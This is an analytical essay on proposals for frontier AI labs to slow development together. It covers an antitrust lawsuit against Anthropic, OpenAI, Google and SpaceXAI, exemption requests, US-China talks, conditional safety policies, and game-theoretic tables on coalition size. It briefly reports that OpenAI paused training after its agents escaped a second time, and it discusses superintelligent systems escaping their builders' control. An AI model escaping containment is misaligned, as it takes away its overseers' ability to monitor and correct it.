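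*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Google DeepMind's involvement fits Hassabis's offer at Davos to pause only if others did too.

Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf answered in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who can publish a report but cannot stop a training run has much less power. Publication could still help enforce an agreement between rivals, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested, because a company that cheats would have to expect the others to speed up again.

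### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, in a federal court in northern California. They accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain competition, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want the court to forbid the agreement and award them three times their losses. They argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

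The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs treat this as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent. Stan notes that the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake.

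If the companies are in a stag hunt, the simplest way for them to cooperate is to publicly assure each other that they will slow down. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit call that exchange a conspiracy. A company that slowed down by itself and said nothing to its rivals would be safer legally, but it would give them little reason to follow.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for a good reason. Companies that compete on price are in a prisoner's dilemma, because all would earn more if they kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. Customers benefit when the companies fail to cooperate. Competition in AI gives customers better models sooner, but it may also expose them and everyone else to greater danger.

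American courts may not be able to weigh that danger against the loss of competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. One antitrust expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case as a possible obstacle to a safety defence.

The court had not certified a class by 3 October, so the four plaintiffs did not yet represent other subscribers, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). Their complaint is that the companies acted together when no law or agency had told them to. They do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, Fortune reports.

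### The request for an exemption

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year, when senators secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But negotiations continued, and Congress had enacted no exemption by the time of the lawsuit.

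Some people who favour strict regulation agreed with the administration about the motive behind the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself had written that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

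Whether an agreement would shelter the leading companies from competition depends on what it limits. If it limits how much each company may improve its models each year, the leader stays ahead and can spend less to do so. If it caps how capable any model may be, the others can catch up. Outside evaluation costs a large company relatively little, but a new one might struggle to pay for it. A rule that benefits a large company can still protect the public, as the Montreal Protocol did despite DuPont's commercial interest in it.

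In November most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators. This guidance could take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge what they plan to do. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thought that existing law left more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggested. An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, and the European Union abolished its own individual exemptions in 2004.

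Later that month Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a possible law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the field as a whole. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he did not want the law to block stricter state laws or shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A law has the advantage of also binding companies that would never have joined a voluntary agreement, such as Meta under Zuckerberg.

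### "The Chinese won't pause"

In early September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most common argument against slowing down. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

If he is right about China, his conclusion holds whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. But his prediction is hard to test while the United States is racing, because China would then have the same reason to keep racing whether or not it preferred a joint limit.

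The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In September President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping for a state visit, and they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement (2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

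Neither meeting produced a known limit on how fast either country may develop AI. A hotline could still prevent a misunderstanding, since a government that lost control of an AI system could tell the other that this was not an attack. But a hotline is a poor way to check whether either country is holding back on AI development, because each government learns only what the other chooses to report.

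Amodei's proposal may also look one-sided to China. He wanted to negotiate with China while keeping chip export controls, and wanted pacing to preserve the American lead. Germany refused naval limits that would have preserved Britain's lead before 1914. Japan accepted limits that kept its navy smaller in 1922, but that treaty also restricted the stronger side.

### What the companies did after September

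Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that at the end of November Amodei also revealed a training delay. According to Fortune, OpenAI paused some training after the July breach and again in late September, after its agents escaped a second time.

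These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that no company can slow down alone. But they were short, and OpenAI's followed its own accidents. A company may be willing to stop for a few weeks to repair a system it does not trust, but not for a year.

AI companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. According to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models that month.

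Releases are a poor measure of whether development has slowed, because a company may have trained a model months before releasing it. Amodei had also warned that progress would still seem fast. Only the companies and their evaluators could find out, by comparing training runs from before and after September. The releases show that no company stopped competing commercially. Karpf had noted that Amodei was worried, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, which went ahead on 19 November.

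OpenAI's record on outside audits is also mixed. Altman told reporters in July that independent federal auditing made a lot of sense. But Axios reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory audits, including one in Massachusetts. A company can prefer one federal rule to many state ones without contradicting itself, but until Congress passes such a rule, defeating the state bills leaves those states without compulsory audits.

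AI companies' safety policies also let them relax precautions if rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, allows the company to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though OpenAI said it would announce any such change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic once promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Since the policy's 2026 revision, that commitment has depended partly on what competitors do.

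Such a clause makes sense for a single company, since strict safeguards may achieve little if customers can get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. But if every company has one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them, much as one departure unravelled Heal and Kunreuther's group of ten. A conditional promise can also support cooperation, because a company has less to gain from weakening its safeguards if it knows its rivals will respond. This works only if the rivals can see what the company is doing and all of them started from a safe standard.

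Amodei hopes companies will copy each other's good practices too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He calls this a race to the top. It works best for a company in the lead, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

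### How many companies have to join

The size of the smallest viable coalition depends on how the danger arises. Suppose six developers are racing, and each adds an independent 5 percent chance of a disaster in which every developer would lose 100. A developer that holds back adds no danger but loses 10 in business.

| Developers that hold back | Chance of disaster | Expected loss for each that holds back | Expected loss for each that races |
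|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5% | – | 26.5 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 28.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 24.3 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 5% | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 0% | 10 | – |

Three developers are enough to make holding back worthwhile for the group, so *k* is 3. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each of them would do better to leave and race, which saves a developer 10 and adds at most 5 to its own expected loss.

If one determined developer could create the same danger as all six, five developers that held back would still face the 26.5 percent risk and would lose their business as well. No coalition smaller than six would be viable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could make an agreement among themselves worthwhile in the first case, but here they would also need SpaceXAI, Meta and the leading Chinese developers.

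The second case is too pessimistic if the outsiders are behind, because the leaders can then gain some time. For example, the leaders might be eight months ahead of the best outsider.

| Speed of the outsiders | Speed of the leaders | Time until the outsiders catch up | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Stopped | 8 months | 8 months |
| Full | Half | 16 months | 8 months |
| Three-quarters | Half | 32 months | 16 months |

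The extra time is how much later anyone reaches the level at which the outsiders catch up, compared with the leaders going at full speed. If the outsiders do not slow down, the leaders can gain no more time than the length of their lead, whether they slow down or stop. An eight-month lead would therefore not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. Slowing the outsiders by a quarter doubles the gain. This is the strongest argument for combining a slowdown with limits on chip sales, though those limits may make China less willing to sign an agreement.

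The calculation assumes that outsiders progress independently. If they learn mainly by copying the leaders' models, they will slow down when the leaders do, and the leaders can gain more time. If outsiders can steal a model before its release, the lead is shorter than it looks.

Slowing down together also depends on knowing how far ahead the leaders are. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Rivals who had judged OpenAI by the models it sold would have underestimated it. An agreement with China would need embedded evaluators, or something similar, inside Chinese companies too.

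### A race between companies inside a race between states

A government can restrain its own companies much more easily than those companies can restrain one another. During the summer, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks. Nolan reports that American officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

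The United States could probably end most of the race between its own companies by imposing a rule that slows them all. The companies would not need an antitrust exemption to obey it. One reason the government holds back is its race with China. If American leaders believe that China will use any delay to overtake them, they will regard the rule as a danger to the country, even if it would make the companies safer.

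The race between companies in turn makes it harder for the states to agree. Each new American model gives China a reason to speed up, even if the company released it only to take customers from an American rival, because China cannot easily tell what the company's motive was. The companies also have an incentive to emphasise the Chinese threat when a government proposes a rule they dislike, since this turns a commercial argument into one about national security.

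Amodei reversed this reasoning at Davos. He argued that if export controls kept China far enough behind, the American companies could slow down without fear of losing to it. His argument holds only if the controls work and Zuckerberg and Musk are as easy to persuade as Hassabis.

### Which game the companies and states are in

Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits a stag hunt, in which each company would slow down if it were certain that all the others would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would go ahead anyway. Hassabis said at Davos that he would pause if he were certain that all the others would. Statements like his are weak evidence of a stag hunt, because a company that intended to cheat would also have good reason to make them.

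Beliefs about the danger are more informative. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. A risk that high would make the race a stag hunt by the LessWrong essay's numbers. But near the boundary between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, a company holds back only if it is very confident that its rival will too, so it may act just as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

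Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The argument is persuasive if both governments think that a superintelligent system would probably escape its builder's control, because winning the race would then be worth little. But each government has to believe in the danger and believe that the other does too. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China got ahead suggests that he fears losing much more than he fears an accident. Two rational states can therefore keep racing if they disagree about the size of the danger.

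Another view is that the race between states is partly self-fulfilling. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies, and how China would react if the United States came close to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted. If leaders exaggerate the prize, they will race for something that may not exist, and each will treat the other's effort as proof that the prize is real.

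This story explains the rivalry between states better than the one between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors whatever anyone believes about China. Chinese developers are real competitors too, since their freely available models have been closing the gap. The story may add the belief that second place means ruin. Governments could weaken that belief without trusting each other much, for example by finding out how much military advantage a lead of a few months would give.
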